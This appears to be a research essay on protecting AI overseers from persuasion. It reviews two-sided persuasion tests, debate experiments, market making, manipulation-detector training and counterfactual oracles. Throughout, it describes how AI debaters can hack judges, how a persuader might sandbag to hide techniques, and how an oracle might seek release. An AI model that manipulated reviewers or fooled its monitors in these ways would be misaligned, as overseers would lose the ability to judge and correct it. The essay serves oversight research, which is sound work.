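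The auditor could also check for omissions by giving the conversation to people who know the subject and asking what they would have added. This works well for facts such as unpaid loans and runaway notices. It works less well for Helen's conclusion that an accident of birth creates no special duty to her parents, because philosophers disagree about it. If the companion argued for that conclusion openly and accurately, and would have argued differently if the facts had been different, the auditor would have no grounds for calling the argument manipulation, but would still not know whether Helen was right to accept the conclusion.

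## Judgements that resist persuasion

After an AI has been talking to an overseer for months, it is hard to reconstruct how she came to hold a view. An auditor could instead measure how much the view depends on which side the AI took. A persuasion-resistant judgement stays nearly the same whichever side a strong persuader argues. Researchers can check for this with a two-sided test, in which they randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the strongest case they can find for a claim and the other the strongest case against it, and compare how many in each group approve.

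Imagine that reviewers take this test on two rules for medical chatbots (the figures are invented). The rule "do not lie to patients for profit" wins approval from 92% of those who heard the case for it and 88% of those who heard the case against it. For the rule "do not volunteer a grim prognosis", the figures are 71% and 34%. If nobody moves away from the side they hear, the reviewers divide like this:

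| Rule | Approve either way | Refuse either way | Follow the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not lie for profit | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Do not volunteer a grim prognosis | 34% | 29% | 37% |

Overseers can rely only on the approval of the rule against lying, because an AI that chose the arguments could change very few of those votes. On the prognosis rule, the AI could usually determine the verdict, and a panel would give it more control than a single reviewer does. If five reviewers decide independently and the majority wins, the panel approves the prognosis rule 85% of the time after the case for it and 22% of the time after the case against it.

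The test also gives a minimum error rate for the reviewers, even if nobody knows the right answer. Roughly half of them are wrong about the prognosis rule whether or not the rule is right. If it is right, the 29% of one group and 66% of the other who refused it are mistaken, or about 48% overall. If it is wrong, about 53% are mistaken. For the rule against lying, 10% are mistaken if the rule is right and 90% if it is wrong. A wide gap therefore proves that many people are mistaken, as long as the question has a right answer. A narrow gap can mean that nearly everyone is right or that nearly everyone has the same prejudice.

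### What a pass leaves open

Testing a judgement against one persuader doesn't show that it would resist a stronger one. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI tried to change the correct answer that each participant was most sure of. It changed 42% of those answers through conversation, but only 17% with a one-line message naming the wrong answer. A researcher who had tested only the one-line message would have greatly overestimated how well these judgements resist persuasion. Similarly, a judgement that resists this year's AI may not resist next year's, so developers would have to repeat the test with a persuader at least as strong as the system they want to check.

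Small studies can also make a judgement look resistant. With 50 people in each group, a result of 92% and 88% is compatible with a true gap of between about 8 points in the unexpected direction and 16 points in the expected one. With 500 in each group, the range is about 0 to 8. A developer who counted "no significant difference" as a pass could pass almost any judgement by testing few enough people. It would be better to set a tolerance in advance, such as ten points, and require the whole range to fall within it.

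### Which people resist

Developers could also look for resistant people, but the experiments offer little help in finding them.

How well a judgement resists persuasion depends most on how confident the person is in it. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which participants' confidence had averaged 21–23%, and the AI persuaded them 84% of the time. That was twice its rate in the third experiment, where participants started at 95% confidence. Overseers judging an unfamiliar rule are probably closer to the less confident group.

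Feedback on whether the AI had been right helped people resist an unreliable adviser by a similar amount whether or not they were sure of their own answer. After the AI had got four answers out of four wrong, it persuaded 89% of unsure participants without feedback and 61% of those with it. Among confident participants, feedback lowered the share persuaded from 48% to 21%. The figures for unsure participants come from two separate experiments, in which the AI was right about half the time on the last question, so the comparison is rough. Still, most unsure people kept following an adviser they had seen get all four earlier answers wrong, perhaps because they had no other basis for an answer.

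Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition". Jones and colleagues found that the AI's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in a participant's score on this trait. A developer who hired only reviewers one standard deviation above average could therefore expect a success rate of 42% to fall to about 38%.

Prior knowledge ought to make people harder to persuade, but it is difficult to select people who have it, because self-rated experts were no harder to persuade than other participants. In a preregistered test, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's familiarity with language models, trust in them and breadth of news reading made no difference to how far a model moved their political views. Knowing a lot about the particular question may still protect people, as it may have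 protected American voters' views of Trump, but a general reputation for being well informed seems a poor substitute.

### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

In the experiment from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ordinary AI debate made human judges 10% more accurate than a single AI adviser did. But even carefully chosen overseers will get some questions wrong without knowing which. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a version of debate that allows for this. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, and that nobody knows which ones.

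One AI, the advocate, argues that a statement is true, and its argument eventually rests on people's answers to simple questions. An opposing AI, the critic, chooses up to 1% of all questions and can replace people's answers to them with any answers it likes. If both AIs argue perfectly, the advocate wins exactly when its argument would still hold no matter which 1% of questions people answered wrongly.

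The critic can't write out its whole list, because there are too many possible questions. The researchers suggest freezing a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, with no memory of the others. They can then check that the copy isn't rejecting too much by testing it on a random sample.

Letting a critic reject a limited number of judgements protects overseers from arguments that depend on a few bad ones. If the case for a rule depends on what reviewers think of one unusual patient, the critic can defeat it by rejecting that judgement. If the case draws on hundreds of separate judgements about medicine, law and family life, and would still hold without some of them, the critic can't reject enough to defeat it.

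The 1% could refer to different sets of questions, and each choice has a problem. If it refers to the questions people ordinarily answer, the debaters may concentrate on strange ones, and people could get most of those wrong while being right 99% of the time in ordinary life. Also, if a narrow subject such as prognoses makes up less than 1% of the questions, the critic can replace every human answer about it, and the advocate can no longer use those answers to defend a sound rule. If the 1% refers instead to the questions that come up in the debates, the developers know what those questions are but have less reason to think people get 99% of them right.

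A reader asked how anyone could check the error rate without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Another was that developers would raise the allowance until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. That would set the allowance by what is practical rather than what is safe. The two-sided test could help by showing when an assumed error rate is too low. If 5% of ordinary questions behaved like the prognosis rule, and the AI argued each side equally often, those questions alone would make more than 2% of the answers wrong.

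### Predicting where an opinion will settle

Another proposal is to keep presenting arguments until they stop having any effect. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training method with two AIs and a person. One AI, the predictor, estimates how likely the person is to say yes to a question after hearing all the arguments. The other, the trader, offers an argument that will shift this estimate as far as possible in either direction. The predictor makes a new estimate, the trader offers a new argument, and they repeat this until the estimates stop changing. The predictor scores higher the closer its estimates are to the person's final opinion, and the trader scores higher the further each argument moves the next estimate. Developers then discard the trader and keep the predictor.

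The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if something turns out to be true. Suppose a "yes" share costs 60 cents and a "no" share 40 cents, and a trader with $6 can change the probability by making an argument. If his argument raises the probability to 80%, he buys ten "yes" shares and expects to make $2. If it lowers the probability to 30%, he buys fifteen "no" shares and expects to make $4.50. He profits from any argument that moves opinion, so a price that stays the same suggests that nobody has such an argument left.

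A price can be stable even when the judgement it predicts is not resistant to persuasion. Suppose one side has a fallacy that nobody can answer. Someone who hears both cases ends up 90% convinced and stays there, so the predictor reports 90%. A two-sided test would reveal the problem, because people who heard only the opposing case would give a very different answer. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince people more than true ones do, even after people have heard every counterargument. He hopes to reduce this risk by letting the trader question an earlier copy of itself and expose its lies, but that might not reveal a fallacy that contains no lie.

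The price may also never settle. In an earlier example, a listener moved halfway towards each new argument on a scale from 0 to 100. If the trader kept finding equally strong arguments for each side in turn, the listener's opinion would swing between about 33 and 67 forever. Another commenter worried about the opposite problem, that a trader's first argument might persuade the person to stop reading. Her opinion would then be stable whatever arguments came later.

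Dai asked what would happen with a question that takes far longer to settle than anything in training. His example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still haven't settled after centuries of argument. Dai thought the answer after a fixed number of rounds might depend mostly on that person's background and psychology. Hubinger said he could not tell what a trained predictor would do, and would prefer to put off irreversible decisions while people are still working things out. Approving a powerful AI's values could be one of those decisions.

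Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without people, with one copy of a language model making the predictions and another acting as trader. They used questions with known answers, including everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS and Scruples collections. On the three sets of moral questions, the Qwen models' final predictions were on average 6–10% more accurate than their first ones. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a 1% loss to a gain of just under 2%. The researchers assumed that both copies acted in good faith and did not test the method against deception. They also treated predictions as settled once the last three fell within 0.2 of each other, so a prediction could count as settled even if it had just moved from 0.42 to 0.6, from probable refusal to probable approval.

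### Training a persuader to expose its tricks

Overseers might resist persuasion better if they knew which tricks to look for. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes studying how an AI misleads people about questions researchers can already answer, such as many in science and history. In a secure setting, researchers would train a powerful AI to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second AI would study the conversations and describe the persuader's tricks in terms people can understand. Simpler AIs would then learn to spot these tricks and warn overseers about them, including in arguments about claims nobody can check. The persuader would train again on people who receive the warnings, and the cycle would repeat until the persuader found no new tricks. Developers would never release the persuader.

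A draft of the proposal, *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), suggests that the warnings could include numbers. For example, a warning might say that an AI is three times as likely to use a technique when it is lying as when it is telling the truth. An overseer who was 80% sure of a claim should then lower her confidence to 57% if the AI uses that technique to argue for it.

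Jones and colleagues' transcripts allow a small test of the idea because the researchers knew which side was right. They had a language model label the features of each conversation. AIs that argued for false answers were more likely to acknowledge the participant's point of view before disagreeing, and less likely to use mathematics or appeal to general principles. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

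The same transcripts show that a list of tricks could quickly go out of date. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of its conversations and the newer GPT-5 in 8%. But when arguing for a falsehood, GPT-5 used misleading statements 84% of the time, up from 66% for GPT-4.5. Warnings about flattery would have done little to protect people from GPT-5. Davidson proposes repeating the training with each new generation of models, so that the detectors learn to spot new tricks before overseers encounter them.

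He doubts that the approach would work on AIs far more intelligent than people, because people may be unable to understand some of the AIs' techniques. He also notes that the detectors would miss some manipulation by omission, such as an AI never mentioning anything good about a group it wants to undermine. A persuader that understood the purpose of the exercise might deliberately perform badly and save its best techniques for later. That would spoil the two-sided test too, because judgements would seem resistant when the persuader was holding back.

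Dai asked whether any of this would work in philosophy, where nobody has a list of known truths to train on and some tricks may be unique to the subject. Lukas Finnveden replied that one of the few promising ways to improve reasoning about such questions is to find habits that work where people can check the results, and apply them where they can't. He thought evolution and culture had produced nearly all human ability to reason about philosophy in this way. Dai thought this might help, but that philosophy may partly use a different kind of thinking, which practice on checkable questions would not improve.

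A two-sided test could show whether the warnings carry over to moral questions, even if nobody knows the right answers. Researchers could train detectors on factual claims, then repeat the test on the prognosis rule with the detectors switched on. If the gap fell from 37 points to 10, the warnings would have made reviewers harder to steer. But the gap would also shrink if the warnings made reviewers ignore every argument, so researchers should check that people can still learn from sound arguments on questions with known answers.

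Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, compared the proposal to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. Criminals, advertisers and autocrats would want any technique that reliably works on people, and training the public to resist these techniques might be impossible without revealing them. Davidson also lists leaks as a risk. His plan may therefore be safer to use with a small group of overseers than with the public, although a developer would still have a tested guide to manipulating people.

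### Hard moral questions from easy ones

Few experiments come close to a two-sided test on moral questions, and their results are discouraging for difficult cases. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a language model argued against the answers older people had given to two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. About 32% of participants reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma.

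These reversal rates give a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of diverting the trolley, and the AI can reverse 35% of judgements on either side. If all 100 hear the case for diverting it, 14 of the 40 opponents change their minds and approval rises to 74. If they all hear the case against it, 21 of the 60 supporters change their minds and approval falls to 39. The gap is 35 points, and it would equal the reversal rate whatever the initial split. This assumes that the AI is equally persuasive in both directions and that people who hear their own side keep their view. Some people might also have changed their answer just because they thought about it again. Even so, neither dilemma looks likely to pass.

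Lyu and colleagues argued opposite sides to similar people, which moved their views apart. But the study's scores pool answers to 20 dilemmas, so they don't show whether any single judgement resisted persuasion.

Researchers tend to choose dilemmas because people disagree about them, so judgements probably resist persuasion on a much larger share of all moral questions than these experiments suggest. Most people, for example, are unlikely to be talked into approving of chatbots that cheat sick people. But judgements like this rule out only obviously bad values, and overseers need the most help with subtly bad ones.

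Resistant judgements would therefore be more useful if they could help answer harder questions. Two easy judgements bear on the prognosis rule. A chatbot should not lie to a patient who asks directly whether he is dying, and it should not force the news on a patient who has said he doesn't want to hear it. Both would probably pass a two-sided test, but neither covers a patient who has said nothing. To decide that case, reviewers need a further premise, such as that people are entitled to the facts unless they decline them. An AI could argue for or against that premise, so the premise needs its own two-sided test. If it fails, the two easy judgements do not settle the rule.

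Long arguments can also fail because small chances of error add up. If an argument needs all 50 of its judgements to be sound, and each independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the argument holds only 36% of the time. If it needs only half of them, it is almost certain to hold. Similarly, *Debate update*, a post about the limits of debate, argues that people can check an argument if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. The post concludes that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

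In the comments on his post, Hubinger suggested that a person who can add only two numbers at a time could check the sum of a long list by relying on the predictor's answers for each half of the list, then each quarter, and so on down to single numbers. A commenter pointed out that this works because each step is simpler than the one before. Otherwise, two mistakes can support each other, as when 8 − 5 = 2 is justified by 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 is justified by 8 − 5 = 2.

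Moral questions often have no obvious simpler version, which makes circular arguments harder to spot. An AI might argue that doctors should be honest because patients need to trust them, and several pages later that patients' trust matters because it lets doctors be honest. Reviewers who tested each claim separately might find both persuasion-resistant, although neither gives the other independent support.

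## Two AIs arguing before a human judge

If developers can't make overseers harder to persuade, they could instead give every persuader an equally able opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

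Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison. An overseer who learns about an AI's values mainly from that AI is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

### Lying and refuting a lie

Debate rests on the premise that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many of them are below 500 and how many are above, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and Alice has to split that range again. After about ten splits, she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, and the judge only has to check that number.

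Irving and colleagues also make the point with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If one AI supplies an answer and a proof, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably also includes many problems with no short proof. The researchers say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

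An honest debater may be sure that its opponent's 200-step argument is wrong without being able to say which step fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use little computation to build an argument that an honest one could refute only with an infeasible amount. The paper proposes rules that let the honest side win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if certain assumptions about the stability of the argument hold.

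Even so, an opponent can point out facts that a single persuader leaves out. In the chemical leak example, a second AI trying to win would have told the listener that the plant's director had announced her retirement a year earlier.

Chess ratings give a rough way to calculate how much information a debate could restore. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Suppose arguing for the right answer is worth 100 points (an invented figure). If the debaters are equally skilled, the right answer wins 64% of debates and the wrong one 36%, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If the AI defending a proposal is 200 points stronger than its critic, the proposal wins 85% of the time when it is right and 64% when it is wrong, and the ratio falls to 1.3. As the gap in skill grows, the ratio approaches 1, because the proposal wins almost every debate whether it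 is right or wrong.

Irving and colleagues therefore want debaters of equal skill, and suggest using the same model for both. This removes the advantage of skill, but it doesn't make the right answer easier to defend. If the right answer were no easier to defend, each side would win half the time, and a win would be no evidence that its answer was right.

### Experiments with human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read and the human judges couldn't. Judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. That is about the same as the 89% that people who could read the story had scored on similarly hard questions.

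Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and send the one that another model expected to work best. With an AI as judge, this made debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. The finding supports the idea behind debate, that persuasive AIs can help a judge when they argue against each other, even if a more persuasive AI arguing alone does harm. But the judges also had an unusual protection, software that marked every quotation that matched the story, so they knew which evidence was real. Nobody can check a moral premise against a text in that way.

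Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. They assessed claims about the disease before and after hearing from either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate). Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

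The consultancy results look worse when judges' agreement is treated as evidence that the AI is right. The paper's breakdown implies that judges ended up endorsing the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Before the consultant spoke, their own answers had matched its answer 62% of the time when it was right and 39% when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.6. The consultant made judges more likely to agree with it but made their agreement less informative, as the argument against endorsement predicts. Debate raised the ratio from 1.7 to 2.3.

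Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and only five for sceptics, a difference that chance could explain. Debate seems to have helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who were right and at least 70% confident, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those who were wrong and equally confident, only a third switched to the right answer after a debate, which was no better than after a consultancy. Debate may therefore do little to change the minds of overseers who start out firmly committed to a bad value.

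In the largest recent test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether chemists have made mirror images of biological molecules. Each judge answered a question, read a short debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The debaters weren't given a text that the judges couldn't see, so their advantage was that they knew more than the judges.

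| Study | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

(The 60% in the top row comes from judges who answered unaided, not from the same people beforehand.)

The gain in the bottom row, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant, but the judges who read debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while those who met a consultant started at 51%. Someone who forgot their first answer and guessed again would also have moved towards 50%. After the debate, judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, which by itself is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate beat consultancy, but weak evidence that debate made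 people good judges.

Voting produced a stronger result. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' answers and gave more weight to the more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. The researchers did this with answers they had already collected, so the analysis needs repeating with groups set up in advance. Letting judges discuss a debate afterwards didn't help, since accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

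Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had argued that debate could still be useful on questions it can't settle, as long as judges know when they are unsure. A developer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, although in this experiment that would have meant setting aside 72% of all verdicts.

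Overseers can hold debates about only a few of the situations an AI will face, so what judges learn from those debates needs to carry over to other situations. Carro and colleagues tested this by having some judges read a debate on one claim and then answer a different question on the same topic. These judges' accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because these judges finished about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the comparison can't show that the two groups did equally well.

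### AI judges and panels

People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so developers will want AIs to do most of the judging. In the 2026 experiments, AI judges gained much less than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the answers and that the small ones were too weak to evaluate the arguments.

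When AI judges make mistakes, they often approve wrong answers, the type of error that matters most for a sign-off. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that such approvals made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of task, models and format it examined. The weakest pair of models approved wrong answers and rejected right ones about equally often.

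Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges, instructing some to start from the true view of a topic and others from a false one. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it. The rates were 26% and 18% in panels of three, and 17% and 9% in panels of seven. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while 28% of those with the wrong answer corrected it.

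These switches happened while judges were discussing a debate among themselves, so they don't directly test whether a debater can lie more easily than an opponent can refute the lie. Like the human results, they do suggest that a panel should vote before it talks. The difference in the panels of three may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which change helped.

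### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

A debater in training is rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, whether or not its claims are true. If judges reliably fall for some kind of argument, training will teach debaters to use it. Researchers call this judge hacking. Irving and colleagues raised the problem in 2018, asking what happens when a judge already believes a false statement and no reply will change her mind. They suggested using several judges, finding out who judges well, and learning which questions people can't judge confidently.

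Voudouris, Witte and Akata returned to the problem in 2026 with a paper that calls for solutions. According to Carro and colleagues' (2026) summary of the paper, dishonest debaters can win when judges make systematic errors, and juries might reduce this risk if their members' biases differ enough. The earlier idea of letting a critic reject a small share of human answers instead limits how much a debater can gain from each error.

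Existing experiments are weak evidence of how bad judge hacking would get. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a fixed set of claims and didn't train them against the judges. A trained debater could search all the claims it might plausibly make for the one where the judges' biases help it most. Two experiments from 2026 did train debaters, but with AI judges and on mathematical questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, reports that a single model trained on an AI judge's scores learned to please the judge without solving the problems, and that debate training reduced this. In the other experiment, which Carro and colleagues cite, debate training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

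Irving and colleagues expected that if one AI in a debate tried to manipulate the judge, the other could win by pointing it out. They also recommended short statements, so that no single message could do much damage. Pointing out manipulation works if the other AI recognises it and the judge believes the warning. An appeal to a prejudice that the judge doesn't regard as a weakness is harder to expose, because an AI that calls it a prejudice sounds to the judge as if it is arguing for the wrong side.

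### Debates with no answer key

In all these experiments somebody knew the right answer, so researchers could count how often the right side won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives examples of questions people might ask debaters, including what the solution to a set of equations is and which of two immigration policies does more good for society. A judge can check a proposed solution by putting it into the equations, but she has no comparable test for the policies.

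Irving and colleagues doubted that success on simple factual questions would carry over to complex moral ones, and asked whether people would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments". Debate also suits some questions better than others, because the debaters follow one disputed line until the judge can settle it, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. This could work well if the dispute about grim prognoses is over how many patients suffer lasting distress. But if both AIs agree on that number and disagree about how much distress matters compared with knowledge, there may be no smaller question left for the judge to check.

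Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four AI models for their views several times, in different words, and kept only the questions that each model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had given.

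This result supports only the claim that an AI argues less persuasively for something it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues take it as support for the broader premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they acknowledge that a debater who sincerely believes something false may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth.

This becomes serious when both debaters hold the same mistaken view. Suppose training has led two copies of one model to believe that chatbots should always volunteer a grim prognosis, and suppose that arguing for a sincere belief gives a debater a 100-point rating advantage. The side defending the rule then wins 64% of debates, whether the rule is right or wrong. If developers hold 25 separate debates and go by the majority, that side wins more than nine times in ten. Even if the judges are careful and independent, the result mostly reflects what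 the debaters already believed. Using one model for both sides solves the problem of unequal skill but makes this kind of shared bias certain.

Even if both AIs believe the rule is right, the one assigned to attack it can still find flaws, because it wins only by attacking well. A good lawyer can likewise find the weak point in a case she thinks is just. But the AI can raise only the objections that occur to it, and the judge may never hear an objection that both AIs learned to regard as irrelevant.

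Another difficulty is that the original proposal lets debaters choose their answers, so two AIs with the same bias would give the same answer and the judge would hear no case against it. Irving and colleagues see the free choice as a strength, since nobody has to lie, and they hope training will lead both AIs to give the true answer.

The debaters might also agree on whatever the judge wants to hear. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told the models about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' beliefs, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice, and asked which side they would rather defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, but rarely switched when they weren't told about a judge. If two debaters behaved like this in a review of an AI's values, they would compete to confirm the overseer's existing view.

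A judge's own leanings can affect the verdict even when the debaters disagree. In about 85% of its verdicts in the 2025 experiment, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the same answer to a question whichever models argued for it. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a large part. But one side may usually have had the better case, particularly since some of the dilemmas were chosen to be easy. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and there was no answer key to help tell them apart. A human judge who relied on her prior beliefs would resemble Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener, who keeps her original opinion because opposing stories cancel out.

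Asking which side argued better may not help either. GPT-5 compared arguments from the same model without knowing the model's beliefs, and it rated those that went against the beliefs as clearer and more relevant, although they had won less often with the other judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying, at least in people, takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments. An overseer who rewarded elaborate reasoning might therefore favour positions the AI did not believe.

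Developers could still make a win on a moral question more informative. They could record each debater's view beforehand, use models from different developers, and have every pair argue both sides. They could also measure how often debaters win across many questions when they argue for what they believe. If that figure were 64%, and the prognosis rule also won 64% of its debates between AIs that already favoured it, those wins would add no evidence beyond the AIs' own beliefs. If the rule won 90%, the difference would have to come from something else, either the merits of the rule or the judges' prior leanings.

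## Evaluators who never hear the AI's case

Even in the best debate, the judge reaches her verdict after listening to persuasive AIs. Developers could instead rely on an insulated evaluator, an overseer who judges without hearing the AI's case. In the running example, hearing a strong persuader cut the likelihood ratio of reviewers' approval from 4.5 to 1.06. If developers also trained the AI only on insulated judgements, it would gain nothing by being persuasive. But it is hard to get useful work out of an AI when its evaluators can't listen to it.

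### Sealing a few of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied "oracles", AIs that can affect the world only by answering questions. They made the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes the incentive to give such an answer, but also any incentive to answer well.

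Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question that later events will settle, such as how much profit a company will make next year.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw seals a small share of the answers.
4. If the answer is not sealed, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
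5. If the answer is sealed, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

Suppose a developer asks an oracle 100,000 questions and seals 1% of the answers. An automated system scores the roughly 1,000 sealed answers, and people read the other 99,000 or so, which don't affect the oracle's reward. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, and it does best by answering every question as if the answer will be sealed, however small the sealed share is. If the reward is the negative squared error, its best answer is the average outcome it expects when nobody reads the answer.

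The disadvantage is that the answers predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on the ones people saw.

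An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read would do better to forecast 10.5, because the forecast would make itself true. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy so that it gains no reward from influencing people. People who ask about future risks may even prefer this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that they want warnings they can prove wrong by taking precautions. In that paper's version of the design, answers are sealed only in the imagined world in which the AI plans, so nobody has to discard a real answer. But this leaves no real sealed answers to check the AI's forecasts against.

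### Forecasting a panel's verdict

No later event will show whether medical chatbots should volunteer a grim prognosis, so the automated system has nothing to score an answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the oracle to questions that people can specify carefully in advance. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is sealed.

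For values, the closest equivalent is to have the AI forecast what people will conclude. Developers could ask it what share of a panel would approve the prognosis rule after studying it for a week without AI help. They would convene the panel only if the answer was sealed, and score the AI by how close its forecast came to the panel's verdict.

Christiano described a similar scheme, set out in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, in which a coin toss decides whether the system consults a person. Either way, the system predicts the feedback the person would give and acts on that prediction. The predictor doesn't need to judge better than people do, but it must not be able to predict the coin toss. The scheme saves human time, but it doesn't insulate the person from the AI's persuasion. If the person reads the AI's proposal and arguments, the system learns to predict the approval of someone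 it has already persuaded, so an insulated panel must receive the question without the AI's answer.

Because few such panels are needed, each one can be slow and expensive. Ten people working 40 hours at $50 an hour cost $20,000 per question. Panels for all 100,000 questions would cost $2 billion, compared with $20 million for the 1,000 sealed ones.

Even if one answer is sealed, the panel may have read the AI's answers to related questions. Developers could prevent this by sealing whole topics. If the 100,000 questions fall into 1,000 topics of 100 questions each, sealing ten topics still gives 1,000 scored answers. But the forecasts would be tested on only ten topics, which may not be typical. Developers also couldn't ask another AI about a sealed question, because the first AI might then be predicting opinions that the second had influenced.

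Sealing changes what training rewards, but it doesn't restrain an AI whose goal is already to get people to approve something. If it inserts persuasive arguments into 100 of its 100,000 answers, on average one of those 100 will be sealed, and there is a 37% chance that none will be. Accepting only percentages as answers would help, since a number leaves little room for argument.

### Rating an action the AI did not take

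In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues considered an agent that can interfere with its own ratings. Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

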